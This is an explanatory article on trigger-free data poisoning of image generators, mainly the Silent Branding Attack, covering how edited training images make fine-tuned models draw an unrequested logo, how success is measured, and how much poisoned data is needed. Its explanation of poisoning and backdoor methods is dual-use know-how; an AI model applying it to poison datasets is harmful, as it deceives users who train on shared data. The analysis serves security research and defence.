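# Trigger-free data poisoning of image generators: how much poisoned data it takes and what keeps it hidden

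## What is trigger-free poisoning of an image generator?

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX learn to generate images from written prompts by training on large collections of captioned images. In a data poisoning attack, someone changes part of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In most earlier poisoning attacks on image generators, the effect depends on a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or subject in the prompt. A trigger-free attack needs no trigger, so its effect appears on ordinary prompts.

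*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the South Korean university KAIST, is the main study of trigger-free poisoning. It begins with a fictional company, "Avengers", whose owner wants wide exposure for a new logo. The attacker takes a high-quality image dataset, edits the logo into some of the pictures so that it looks like part of the scene, leaves the captions unchanged, and uploads the result to a site where people share training data. A user downloads the dataset, notices nothing odd and trains a model on it. When the user later asks the model for a photo of a backpack on a sunny hill, the backpack in the image has the Avengers logo on it.

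The company is invented, and Jang and colleagues report no real case of such a dataset in circulation. But they did poison copies of two image sets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and train models on the results. One set was 3,000 images from a collection of 1.2 million made with the commercial generator Midjourney, and the other was 78 tarot cards.

### How a model learns from captioned images

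Each item of training data is a pair, an image $x$ and a caption $y$. The caption describes only part of the image. For example, "A man on a bench" leaves out the colour of the bench and the bag next to it.

The models in question are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise. An encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, $z$, because working on that array takes less computation than working on every pixel. The training program then draws random noise $\epsilon$, picks a random step $t$, and mixes image and noise into $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$. A fixed schedule sets the two coefficients, so that at some steps the image is nearly clean and at others the noise all but buries it. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step number and $\tau(y)$, a numerical version of the caption, and has to guess the noise. Its training loss is

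$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the added noise and the network's guess, averaged over images, noise draws and steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

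The formula applies equally to the parts of an image that the caption mentions and the parts it omits. An unmentioned logo on a backpack takes up part of $z$, so the network lowers its loss by predicting the noise there too.

Few people train such a model from scratch. They do fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and they often do it with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, explain, LoRA freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction to it:

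$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, with $r$ far smaller than $m$ or $n$. The user can adjust the factor $s$ to make the correction stronger or weaker. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and $r = 8$, the correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. People share the finished adapters, which are files of roughly 2 to 200 megabytes, small enough to share easily. Chen and colleagues cite a case study by the computing company Runpod, which reports that 868,069 LoRAs are trained per month on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Most of the KAIST experiments also used LoRA, on an open model named SDXL.

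The tarot set represents a second practice, style personalization, in which a user has a few dozen pictures in one style and wants new pictures to match. DreamBooth, a common method for this, ties a subject or style to a made-up identifier in the training captions, which the user later includes in prompts to produce that subject or style. (Civitai lists such identifiers as "trigger words", but they have nothing to do with an attack.) The tarot test prompts all open with a style phrase of this sort, which slightly qualifies the term "trigger-free". The phrase is the user's own and does not distinguish the poisoned images from the rest, so it is not the attacker's trigger. But an "ordinary prompt" in those experiments means one in the form that the owner of a tarot model would normally type.

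### Poisoned data and poisoned weights

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on training by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model and its parameters. An attacker might also gain access to the training software's source code. The attacker in the KAIST scenario only poisons the data. The user, acting in good faith, chooses the base model, runs the training and keeps the weights, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model the user chose.

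In much of the other work on image generators, the attacker alters the model itself. In *BAGM* (2023), Vice, Akhtar and colleagues altered the tokenizer (which splits a prompt into units), the text encoder or the image generator itself, so that a word like "burger" brought a particular fast-food brand into the picture. In *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes one or more text encoders and has no access to the data that originally trained them. EvilEdit, which *Trigger without Trace* (2025) contrasts with attacks through poisoned data, changes the weights directly and uses no data. Chen and colleagues' own attacker publishes an attractive LoRA file with a hidden behaviour, so the victim downloads a piece of a model rather than pictures, as in the KAIST case.

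Researchers disagree about whether poisoning the training data or tampering with the weights is the more practical attack. Jang and colleagues think attackers will find it increasingly hard to get access to weights, since people fine-tune open models on their own servers. Chen and colleagues think poisoning data is too demanding because the attacker would have to manipulate massive public datasets, whereas anyone with consumer hardware can train and upload a malicious adapter. These positions are not directly opposed, because they concern different kinds of dataset. The objection about scale fits the web-sized collections behind base models much better than it fits a set of 78 tarot cards. NIST counts both risks as real, because developers scrape training data from many public sources and build on models that third parties have trained.

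Sources use the word "backdoor" differently. Jang and colleagues use it for attacks that need access to the model's weights or to the software that runs the model, and they contrast these with data poisoning (although they head their own results "Backdoor attack effectiveness"). NIST uses it for attacks that rely on a hidden pattern in the input, and counts "backdoor poisoning" as a form of data poisoning. Whether the effect needs a trigger is a separate question from what the attacker tampered with.

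### With and without a trigger

On the second question, *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) has the usual definition of a backdoored image generator: it behaves normally on clean prompts and produces the attacker's content when a hidden trigger appears. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) puts this formally. Write $s$ for an ordinary prompt, $\rho$ for the trigger, $m$ for the malicious content and $f_{\theta'}$ for the tampered model. The attack succeeds if

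$$P\big(m \in f_{\theta'}(s \oplus \rho)\big) \approx 1$$

while the pictures from the plain prompt $s$ stay close to those of the clean model.

Someone then has to type $\rho$. *Tuning Just Enough* points to users who paste in prompts from untrusted sources, and to prompt-rewriting tools that can insert a rare string. Vice and colleagues avoid this problem by using a common word as the trigger, so the attack reaches many people, but only those who ask for a burger. The data-poisoning attack Nightshade is also limited to a particular subject, for example making prompts for a dog produce a cat. The closest triggered attack that adds a logo is in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), where a trigger word makes the model draw a chosen element such as a Nike logo. That attack relies heavily on the captions, which contain the trigger and omit the phrase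 that describes the logo. In the KAIST trigger-free scenario, the attacker does not change the captions.

An attack is harder to hide without a trigger. A triggered attack stays hidden because the model behaves normally on clean prompts, so a tester who does not know $\rho$ could generate thousands of pictures and find nothing. A trigger-free attack has no clean prompts, so it stays hidden only if the logo looks as if it belongs in the picture. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) object in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* that users may notice the unwanted logo.

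Their alternative is a compromised model that generates pictures with a nearly invisible trace of a logo. The logo becomes visible only when the user edits the picture with a second model. On average across six logos, this happened in 32.2% of edited pictures. The attacker distributes a model rather than a dataset, and the editing step acts something like a trigger. When Sun and colleagues hid a Mercedes-Benz badge directly in test images, it appeared in 45% of edits that asked for a car and 4% of those that asked for a bag.

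### The attacker's three aims

Jang and colleagues' formal statement starts from a clean dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ image-caption pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. A poisoning procedure $\mathcal{P}$ takes an image and the logo $L$ and returns an edited image $x_i' = \mathcal{P}(x_i, L)$. The poisoned set is

$$\mathcal{D}_p = \{(x_i', y_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}$$

with each caption exactly as it was. NIST has the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned samples, and this is close to it, except that whoever uploads a dataset could rewrite the captions and here chooses not to. A caption that mentioned the logo would give it away to anyone who read it.

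In the paper, the user trains on $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p$, the union of the clean images and the edited copies. A union would keep every original, so with one edited copy per original, at most half of the training images could be poisoned. But in one experiment, 100% of the training images contain the logo, so the edited images must have replaced the originals in that experiment.

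Training the base model on $\mathcal{D}'$ gives the poisoned model $f_{\theta'}$, and training it on $\mathcal{D}$ gives the clean model $f_{\theta_o}$. The attacker has three goals.

1. The logo appears. For any prompt $p$, the picture $f_{\theta'}(p)$ should contain $L$. An automatic detector compares parts of the picture with a reference copy of the logo, and the attack succeeds on that picture if the similarity passes a set threshold.
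2. The training images look untouched. The visual difference between $x_i'$ and $x_i$ should be close to zero.
3. The model does its ordinary job as well as before. For measures such as image quality, fit to the prompt or fit to the style, $\Delta\mathrm{Perf}(f_{\theta'}(p), f_{\theta_o}(p)) \approx 0$.

The comparison in the third aim is with the clean fine-tuned model, not the base model. Someone who fine-tunes on tarot cards wants the model to generate good tarot cards, and will be suspicious if they come out worse than they expected from the dataset.

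"Any prompt" in the first aim is an ideal, since fewer than half of the test pictures contained the logo even when every training image did. Jang and colleagues therefore score the attack by how often the logo appears and how early in training it first does. The first two aims also conflict, because the logo has to be clear enough for the model to learn its details but change the image very little. Pasting logos in at random doesn't achieve both, because the model learns to draw them but they sit on the picture like a watermark. Jang and colleagues require the logo to go unnoticed only when images are inspected one at a time, and they do not claim that it would escape someone who looked at many of the images together.

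The attack must also meet a practical requirement: it should work for any logo, including one the base model has never seen, such as a new company's. Using unseen logos also makes the experiment cleaner. Eight of the fourteen logos in the study are synthetic and were created for it, so if one appears in a generated picture, the model is very unlikely to have learned it from its original training.

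### What the attacker might want

The motive in the Avengers story is advertising. Jang and colleagues write that users who keep seeing the logo will come to prefer the brand, and cite the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Their experiments support the claim that users would be exposed to the logo, but they assume that this exposure has commercial value. In their human studies, they asked people whether training images looked manipulated and whether generated images contained a logo, but did not measure opinions of the brand. Some users might well resent a logo they had not asked for.

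Jang and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which artists hide a watermark in their own images to protect their copyright.

They also raise the more worrying possibility of using a hate symbol or other offensive material instead of the logo. Other researchers pursued a similar goal in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), where they poisoned a model to produce images resembling hateful memes. But the KAIST experiments used only logos, and their results may not carry over to offensive images. Someone checking the dataset or using the model might overlook a small unfamiliar mark on a backpack but would probably notice a swastika.

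## Why does a model draw a design that nobody asked for?

Captions often leave out things that are in the picture, usually without harm. A thousand captioned photographs will contain plenty of unmentioned cars, lampposts and coffee cups, but a model trained on them doesn't put a lamppost in every picture. A planted logo is different because the same design recurs under captions that have little in common.

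### How an unmentioned design lowers the loss

Suppose the same logo is on a backpack in one training image, a cake box in another and a clock tower in a third, and the captions mention only the backpack, the cake and the tower. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly so that the network predicts the added noise better. Because the word "backpack" appears in the caption of the backpack image, the network learns to draw a backpack when the prompt asks for one. The logo is in all three images, but no word in the captions describes it, so the simplest change that lowers the loss on all three is to draw the logo whatever the caption says.

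This matters most at the noisy steps, where noise hides the image and the network can rely only on the caption and whatever the training images have in common. When the image is nearly clean, part of the logo is still present in the mixture and the network only has to complete it. Generation starts from pure noise, so even a modest learned tendency to add a logo can shape the first faint outlines, which the later steps then sharpen.

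Clean images pull the other way. If the network predicts a logo on a backpack that has none, its guess of the noise is wrong there and the loss goes up. The result depends on the balance between poisoned and clean images, which a little mathematics makes clearer. For a squared-error loss, the best possible guess is the average noise given everything the network receives:

$$\epsilon^*(z_t, t, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon \mid z_t, t, y\right]$$

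A network that made this guess at every step would generate images in the same proportions as they occur in the training data for that caption. Now let the attacker poison a share $r$ of the images, chosen without regard to their captions. Then

$$P(\text{logo} \mid y) = r \quad \text{for every caption } y$$

and the ideal model would draw the logo in a share $r$ of its pictures on any prompt. If the attacker instead puts a trigger word in the captions of the poisoned images and nowhere else, the probability is 1 for captions with the trigger and 0 for the others, however small $r$ is. Clean images therefore dilute a trigger-free attack directly, while a triggered attack mostly avoids them. Jang and colleagues make the same point informally when they say that a trigger reduces interference from clean images.

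Real models fall short of this ideal because nearly every caption in a fine-tuning set is different, so the network has to generalise from one to another, and because the user stops training after a limited number of passes. When every training image had the logo, the formula predicts that every test picture will have it too, but the KAIST models drew it in fewer than half. The formula is still a useful baseline for the experiments.

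### Objects missing from the captions

Jang and colleagues first demonstrated the idea with a toy poop emoji, which is much easier to see than a logo. They fine-tuned SDXL on images of the toy in various places and styles, with captions that did not describe it. When they then gave the model plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every image.

This experiment shows little more than that the effect can happen. Jang and colleagues don't report how many training images they used, or whether every one of them contained the toy. They also don't say how many prompts they tried, so "all the images" could mean a handful. They don't report mixing in toy-free pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well the effect holds up when only some of the training images contain the toy. Nor does it show whether a model would learn a small, blended mark as easily, because they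 made no attempt to hide the toy.

They connect the result to a known failure in personalization. If every picture of someone's dog shows it on the same green couch, the model may put the couch into new pictures of the dog. *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization* (Kim, Park and Rhee, 2024) studies several versions of this failure, including leaked backgrounds, nearby objects and poses. The usual DreamBooth caption, such as "a [v] dog" with [v] as the identifier, doesn't mention the couch, so the model associates the couch with the identifier.

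As a remedy, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to write captions that described the unwanted content, such as the couch, but left out the subject's own details, and trained on those instead. In a survey of 130 people, 68.8% of answers favoured the new captions for keeping unwanted content out, against 10.9% for plain DreamBooth, with the rest undecided. Listing the unwanted objects in a negative prompt, which tells a finished model what to avoid, worked less well. Kim and colleagues suggest that by then the model had entangled the subject and its surroundings too thoroughly to separate them.

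Kim and colleagues changed the captions and the leakage went down, which is better evidence for the caption part of the mechanism than the toy is. It also suggests that leaving the captions alone helps the attacker in another way besides avoiding suspicion. If a caption named the logo, the model could associate the logo with that word, and the logo might then not appear when a prompt lacks it. The analogy is limited because the couch leaks into pictures whose prompts contain the identifier, so a word still triggers it. In the trigger-free Midjourney experiments, no such word distinguishes the poisoned images, and the model has to associate the logo with prompts in general.

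### How often a planted mark comes back

The best independent measurements come from research on protecting images. *DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for artists and other owners to find out whether someone trained a model on their work without permission. The owner applies a faint geometric warp to the images before publishing them, and later generates 50 pictures with a suspect model and checks them with a classifier that recognises the warp. If enough of the pictures carry it, the model probably learned from the warped images.

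Wang and colleagues call this element-level memorization, which means the model reproduces one feature of its training images without copying any of them whole. They tested it with and without a trigger. The trigger-free version changes only the images, so it still works if whoever collects them writes new captions. The triggered version also adds the meaningless word "tq" to the start of the marked images' captions and, later, the test prompts.

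They then varied the share of marked images in a set of captioned Pokémon pictures and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1 on it with LoRA:

| Training images with the mark | Generated pictures with the mark, no trigger | Generated pictures with the mark, trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | no result |

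These figures are fairly close to what the formula predicts. Without a trigger, the share of generated pictures with the mark roughly follows the share of training images with it. With the trigger, the share of generated pictures with the mark is close to 100% from the start, because every training caption containing "tq" belonged to a marked image.

In the trigger-free column, each model produced 50 pictures, so 12% is six pictures and 14% is seven. Across the main fine-tuning experiments, the classifier reported the mark in about 5% of pictures from models that had never trained on it. So there is no sign of an effect at poisoning rates of 2% or 5%, and only a weak one at 10% and 20%. Wang and colleagues say that the trigger-free version fails when too few images carry the mark. They report perfect detection when a quarter of the training images carried it, but their test flags a model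 once roughly 13% of its pictures carry the mark, so perfect detection doesn't mean that most of the pictures did.

Stronger marks also came back more often. When every training image carried the mark, the weakest warp appeared in 76% of generated pictures, the default in 96% and anything stronger in 100%, though image quality got worse as the warp got stronger. The triggered version used the weakest warp by default, so a stronger mark can't explain its advantage. The effect also occurs without LoRA. VQ Diffusion, a different kind of model trained in the standard way on bird photographs, reproduced the trigger-free mark in 96% of pictures, against 6% for a model trained without the mark.

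These percentages don't apply to logos, because a warp alters the whole picture, while a logo covers a small patch and has to be recognisable.

### Copying a picture and learning a mark

Most earlier research on memorization dealt with whole pictures. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated 100,000 images from real users' prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model. About 1.2% of the images were probably copies of training images. The researchers searched only about 40% of the training set, so the true rate was likely higher.

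Somepalli and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on what causes copying, fine-tuning the model on sets in which some images appeared more often than others. Copying generally increased with repetition when every repeat of an image had the same caption, but decreased with repetition when the captions varied, drawn from 20 that a captioning program had written for each image. They explain this by comparing a caption to a key that retrieves a particular image from the model's memory, and say that giving one image many keys weakens each of them. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) similarly attributes copying to large models relying too heavily on particular pairs of caption and image.

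Varied captions make it harder for a model to copy one picture out of 10,000, because something in the prompt has to single that picture out. The branding attack doesn't have this problem. Its logo is spread over thousands of images with different captions, which make up a large share of all the captions, so the prompt doesn't need to single it out. The variety also keeps the model from tying the logo to one prompt, so the logo can appear in response to many.

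The same distinction came up in court when Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, partly because the model sometimes drew Getty's watermark on its pictures. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the technical experts for both sides agreed that this happened because the training images included watermarked ones. They thought the model had probably needed a diverse set of watermarked images and captions to learn the watermark. It would have memorized the whole image if it had been trained on a single watermarked image repeated many times.

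Getty's evidence included 26 watermarked pictures from real use. The full prompt was known for eight of them, and none of those prompts contained Getty's trade marks. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the court found limited and historic trade mark infringement over watermarks in the output of certain versions of the model.

In this real case, a model drew a brand's mark unasked, although nobody had planted it and the training set was vastly larger than a fine-tuning set. The watermark also appears less uniformly than the formula assumes, and the experts agreed that some prompts produce it often and others hardly ever. One likely reason is that watermarks are common on stock and news photographs, whose captions tend to resemble each other, so that kind of wording may act as a weak, accidental trigger. The experts could not say how many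 watermarked images it takes to cause this. The nearest figure they had came from an earlier study, which found that models memorized whole pictures after 200 to 3,000 duplicates.

Jang and colleagues' point about a single repeated image also helps explain why some existing poisoning methods are no use for branding, which needs a logo to appear on different objects, such as backpacks and coffee cups. In Nightshade and a related method, the Feature Matching Attack, the attacker adds computed noise to an image. Aoisoned picture of a dog, for example, still looks like a dog to a person, but its numerical representation is close to that of a chosen picture of a cat. By their account, these methods use many different dog pictures but only one cat picture as the target, so the model learns to produce that one picture. When asked for a dog playing in a pool, it generates the same cat, with no pool.

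Using many different cats as targets doesn't solve this. Jang and colleagues report that what the model learns from the original images then outweighs what it learns from the targets, so the attack has little effect or badly damages image quality. Their evidence is example pictures, with no success rates and no logo among the targets, and they are comparing rival methods with their own. Still, the result is consistent with the model needing an exact element to recur. In the branding attack, the logo is in the pixels, so it can stay the same while everything around it changes.

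## How is success measured?

Jang and colleagues measure the attack's success with two numbers. The logo inclusion rate (LIR) is the share of images generated from unseen prompts in which a detector finds the target logo. The first-attack epoch (FAE) is the first epoch, or pass through the training set, after which at least one of four test images contains the logo. Both measures rely on the same automatic detector, so its faults affect both.

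### How the detector decides

Jang and colleagues built a detector that looks for the target logo in two steps. First, OWLv2, an object-detection model that searches an image for whatever the user names in words, marks every region that could be a logo. They set it to be very permissive, so it misses few logos but also marks many regions that aren't logos. A second model, DINO, then turns each marked region into a list of numbers, which the program compares with the lists for several reference images of the target logo. The references include restyled copies because a logo in a black-and-white drawing looks different from the original.

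Write $\phi(b)$ for the list of numbers that describes region $b$, and $\phi(r_1), \dots, \phi(r_K)$ for those of the $K$ references. The region's score is its average cosine similarity to the references:

$$s(b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\phi(b)\cdot\phi(r_k)}{\lVert\phi(b)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(r_k)\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A picture counts as containing the logo if at least one region above a minimum size scores more than 0.5.

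This detector has reference copies of the logo, which ordinary users do not. LIR therefore measures how often someone who knows what to look for would find the logo, and users may notice it less often. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a general brand-recognition filter would struggle with a completely new brand.

Jang and colleagues also use the detector, with a lower threshold, to build the poisoned dataset, keeping an edited image only if the detector detects the logo in it. The model therefore trains on versions of the logo that this detector can detect, which may make LIR higher than it would be if measured with an independent detector.

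### The logo inclusion rate

For each model, Jang and colleagues generate 100 images. They use the weights after 20 epochs for the Midjourney set and after 50 for the tarot set, which is much smaller and needs more passes for the model to learn its style. If $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$ are the images,

$$\mathrm{LIR} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{b \in x_i} s(b) > 0.5\Big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the picture has a matching region and 0 if it doesn't.

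None of the prompts appeared in training, and none contains the word "logo". The supplement lists about 25 prompts for the Midjourney models, with subjects such as a giraffe near a bench and a bathroom with two sinks, and eight for the tarot models. If those lists are complete, the 100 images include about four per prompt for the Midjourney models and about twelve per prompt for the tarot models. Images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so these 100 are less informative than images from 100 different prompts would be.

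Even if every picture were independent, a model that draws the logo 10% of the time would score between about 4% and 16% in most runs of 100 pictures. Averaging over the eight invented logos reduces this sampling error to about two percentage points, but it also hides differences between logos, some of which may be much easier to learn than others.

### What the 85% check covers

To test the detector, Jang and colleagues showed people some of the pictures in which it had found the logo, along with a reference copy of the logo, and asked whether the logo was there. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, the same question. The people and GPT-4o each agreed with the detector about 85% of the time.

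This test measures false alarms but not missed logos, because the judges saw only pictures in which the detector had found a logo. A distorted logo that scores 0.45 doesn't count towards LIR, even if a person would recognise it at once. The one-sided sample also means that a judge who answered yes to every picture would have agreed with the detector 100% of the time.

The 85% figure also doesn't give the false-alarm rate on pictures without a logo, which matters most when LIR is low. Suppose the checked pictures came from a model with an LIR of 45%. Out of 100 pictures, the detector would flag 45, and the judges would confirm about 38 and reject about 7. If the detector missed no logos, the other 62 pictures had none, and it wrongly flagged about 11% of them. A clean model would then have an LIR of about 11%, slightly more than the 10.5% that Jang and colleagues report when a quarter of the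 Midjourney images are poisoned. But if the checked pictures came from a model with an LIR of 10.5%, the same arithmetic gives a false-alarm rate below 2%. Jang and colleagues don't say in the supplement which poisoning ratios the checked pictures came from.

Running the logo detector on pictures from a clean model would show how often it reports a logo that isn't there. Jang and colleagues don't report this rate in their supplement or on their project page. They show pairs of pictures that a clean and a poisoned model made from the same random starting noise, with the logo only in the poisoned model's picture, but these are selected examples. DIAGNOSIS reports a false-alarm rate of about 5% from the same kind of check on its image warp.

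A clean model's LIR would consist almost entirely of false alarms for the eight invented logos, but for the six real ones it could also include genuine logos that the base model could already draw. Chang and colleagues found that nearly all the image generators they tested put some Apple logos on laptops unasked, and that adding "without brand" to the prompt did not reliably prevent this. The baseline probably depends on the base model too. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with prompts chosen to bring out well-known brands, the expected brand was recognisable in 49% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 62% from SDXL and over 70% from FLUX.

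Malarz and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the KAIST study lacks, testing brand detectors on 1,200 generated pictures with brands and 1,200 without. A detector they trained themselves falsely detected a brand in 14% of the unbranded pictures, their preferred vision-language model did so in 21%, and some other models did so in more than 50%. The detector with the fewest false alarms was also the least accurate overall, at 54%, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that a detector finds the brands that are there. These rates don't carry over to the KAIST detector, which looks for one known logo rather than any of twelve brands and their typical product shapes, but they are a reason not to assume that its false-alarm rate on clean pictures is negligible.

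### The first-attack epoch

Jang and colleagues generate the four test images for the FAE after every epoch, all from a single prompt. For the Midjourney set, the prompt describes a backpack on a sunny hill, and for the tarot set, it is one of the eight evaluation prompts. A backpack is a natural place for a logo, so the backpack prompt may be easier for the attacker than most.

The result depends heavily on the number of images. If each image independently has a chance $p$ of showing the logo, the chance that at least one of $n$ images shows it is

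$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance per image | At least one in 1 image | At least one in 4 images | At least one in 9 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 10.5% | 36% | 63% |
| 45% | 45% | 91% | 99.5% |

A model that omits the logo from more than half its images would still pass the four-image test nine times out of ten.

The effect builds up over training because each epoch gives the attack another chance to succeed. Suppose a model's success rate rises steadily from zero to 10.5% at epoch 20. Half of all training runs would record a first success by epoch 16 with one image per epoch, by epoch 8 with four, and by epoch 5 with nine. The model is the same in all three cases, so an FAE means little without the number of images per epoch.

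### Where the measures came from

Jang and colleagues adapted both measures from SilentBadDiffusion, an attack described in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The attack is meant to make a model reproduce one particular copyrighted picture. The attacker scatters the picture's visual elements across many training images, with captions that describe each element. A prompt that lists all the elements then acts as the trigger.

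Their counterpart to LIR is the copyright infringement rate (CIR). They generate 100 images from the trigger prompt with different random seeds and calculate the share whose similarity to the copyrighted picture exceeds 0.5. For FAE, they generate nine images per epoch from the same prompt. They fine-tune for 100 epochs and average the results over 20 attacks, each with a different target picture.

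CIR is measured on the one prompt the attacker chose, while LIR is measured on prompts the attacker doesn't control. A high CIR therefore doesn't imply that the model's users will see the copyrighted picture, and the two rates aren't directly comparable.

The 0.5 thresholds aren't equivalent either. Wang and colleagues compare whole pictures using SSCD, a model designed to detect copied images. They took their threshold from earlier research and checked it against a pair of images from Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI. They regard the pair's score of 0.47 as support for the threshold, although it falls just below 0.5.

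They also made a measurement more relevant to LIR: how similar each of 400 Pokémon pictures was to its closest match among the other, clean pictures. The average was 0.49 with SSCD but 0.78 with DINO, the kind of model that the KAIST detector uses. Two different Pokémon can therefore easily pass 0.5 on DINO, so the KAIST threshold needs its own test on clean pictures. This doesn't show that the threshold is too low, because logo crops may behave differently from whole cartoon characters and the KAIST score is an average over several references.

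Wang and colleagues also found that similarity rose at first during training and then fluctuated around a plateau. FAE records only the first success, so a model could pass at one epoch and fail at the next without any change in its FAE.

*CopyrightShield* (2024), a defence against SilentBadDiffusion, reuses both measures and defines FAE as the first epoch at which similarity exceeds 0.5. Its formula doesn't include the number of images generated per epoch, although the result depends on that number.

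### A first success after the rate was already 10.5%

Two results in the KAIST study seem to contradict each other. When 25% of the Midjourney images are poisoned, the logo first appears at epoch 28 on average (FAE), yet it is already in 10.5% of the generated pictures at epoch 20 (LIR).

This can't happen as easily in SilentBadDiffusion, where both measures use the same prompt and Wang and colleagues calculate CIR only after training has finished. With 5% poisoned data on their Pokémon set, for example, the final CIR was 9% and the average FAE was 61 epochs out of 100. Jang and colleagues measure LIR at epoch 20 and keep testing for the first logo after that. They also use varied prompts for LIR but only the backpack prompt for FAE, and the logo may be slower to appear on the backpack than in some other scenes.

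The small number of test images explains only part of the gap. At a rate of 10.5%, four images contain no logo 64% of the time, but the test is repeated every epoch. In the imaginary model whose rate climbs steadily to 10.5%, at least one logo has a 99% chance of appearing by epoch 20.

The averages over eight logos probably matter more, because a few slow logos can raise the average FAE while the faster ones keep LIR well above zero. As a hypothetical example, if six logos first appeared at epoch 18 and the other two at epoch 58, the average FAE would be 28, although most of the logos had appeared before epoch 20. An average LIR of 10.5% could, also hypothetically, come from four logos at 21% and four at zero. A logo that never appears has no first epoch to average, and the supplement gives no rule for that case.

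The average FAE of 28 also suggests that the detector wrongly flags far fewer than 5% of backpack pictures, unless the four pictures in each batch hardly change from one epoch to the next. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a batch of four would contain a false alarm about 19% of the time, and the average FAE would be five or six epochs even if the model never learned the logo. The LIR prompts may be harder for the detector because they include stop signs, plates and a clock tower, whose flat, bold shapes look more like logos. False alarms on those pictures could account for some of the 10.5%.

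### Why epochs don't compare across datasets

Epochs are longer on larger training sets. Twenty epochs on 3,000 Midjourney images show the model 60,000 images, counting repeats, while fifty epochs on 78 tarot cards show it only 3,900. An FAE of 10 on the tarot set would therefore mean far less training than an FAE of 10 on the Midjourney set.

A fairer unit is poison exposures, the number of poisoned images multiplied by the number of epochs. With a quarter of 3,000 images poisoned, an FAE of 28 corresponds to 750 × 28 = 21,000 exposures. A model trained on the tarot cards would need about 269 epochs to reach that number, even if every card carried the logo.

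Two attacks can rank differently depending on whether they are measured in epochs or in exposures to poisoned images. With 10% poisoned data, SilentBadDiffusion took an average of 51 epochs to succeed on the Pokémon set and 36 when the targets were Midjourney pictures. But the Pokémon experiment had 842 clean images and roughly 90 poisoned ones, while the Midjourney experiment had 3,000 and roughly 330. The Pokémon attack therefore needed fewer exposures, about 4,800 compared with about 12,000.

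The number of exposures is still only a rough guide. It leaves out the size of each training step and how many images the model processes at once, and 50 passes over the same image give the same count as one pass over 50 different images.

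## How much poisoned data does it take without a trigger?

Jang and colleagues tested the attack with 25%, 50% and 100% of the training images poisoned. They didn't test anything below 25%, so their experiments don't show whether a small fraction would work. Even when every training image contained the logo, fewer than half of the generated images did.

### Results at three poisoning ratios

The table gives averages over the eight invented logos, for SDXL models fine-tuned with LoRA on the 3,000 Midjourney images or the 78 tarot cards. The numbers of poisoned images are based on the assumption that the training set stayed the same size at every ratio.

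| Training set | Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | LIR | FAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 25% | 750 | 10.50% | 28.00 |
| Midjourney | 50% | 1,500 | 25.63% | 19.50 |
| Midjourney | 100% | 3,000 | 45.00% | 10.38 |
| Tarot | 25% | about 20 | 14.25% | 82.25 |
| Tarot | 50% | 39 | 21.25% | 42.50 |
| Tarot | 100% | 78 | 39.68% | 28.00 |

On both sets, a higher poisoning ratio put the logo in more pictures and made it appear earlier. The models' LIRs were only 40% to 57% of the poisoning ratio, whereas an ideal model's LIR would equal it.

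If false alarms don't inflate the 10.5% figure, someone who makes ten unrelated pictures with such a model has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one with the logo.

The amount of poisoned data can be measured as a share of the dataset or as a number of images, and in a small dataset a large share can be very few images. In the tarot set, 25% is about 20 cards, which were enough to put the logo in roughly one generated picture in seven.

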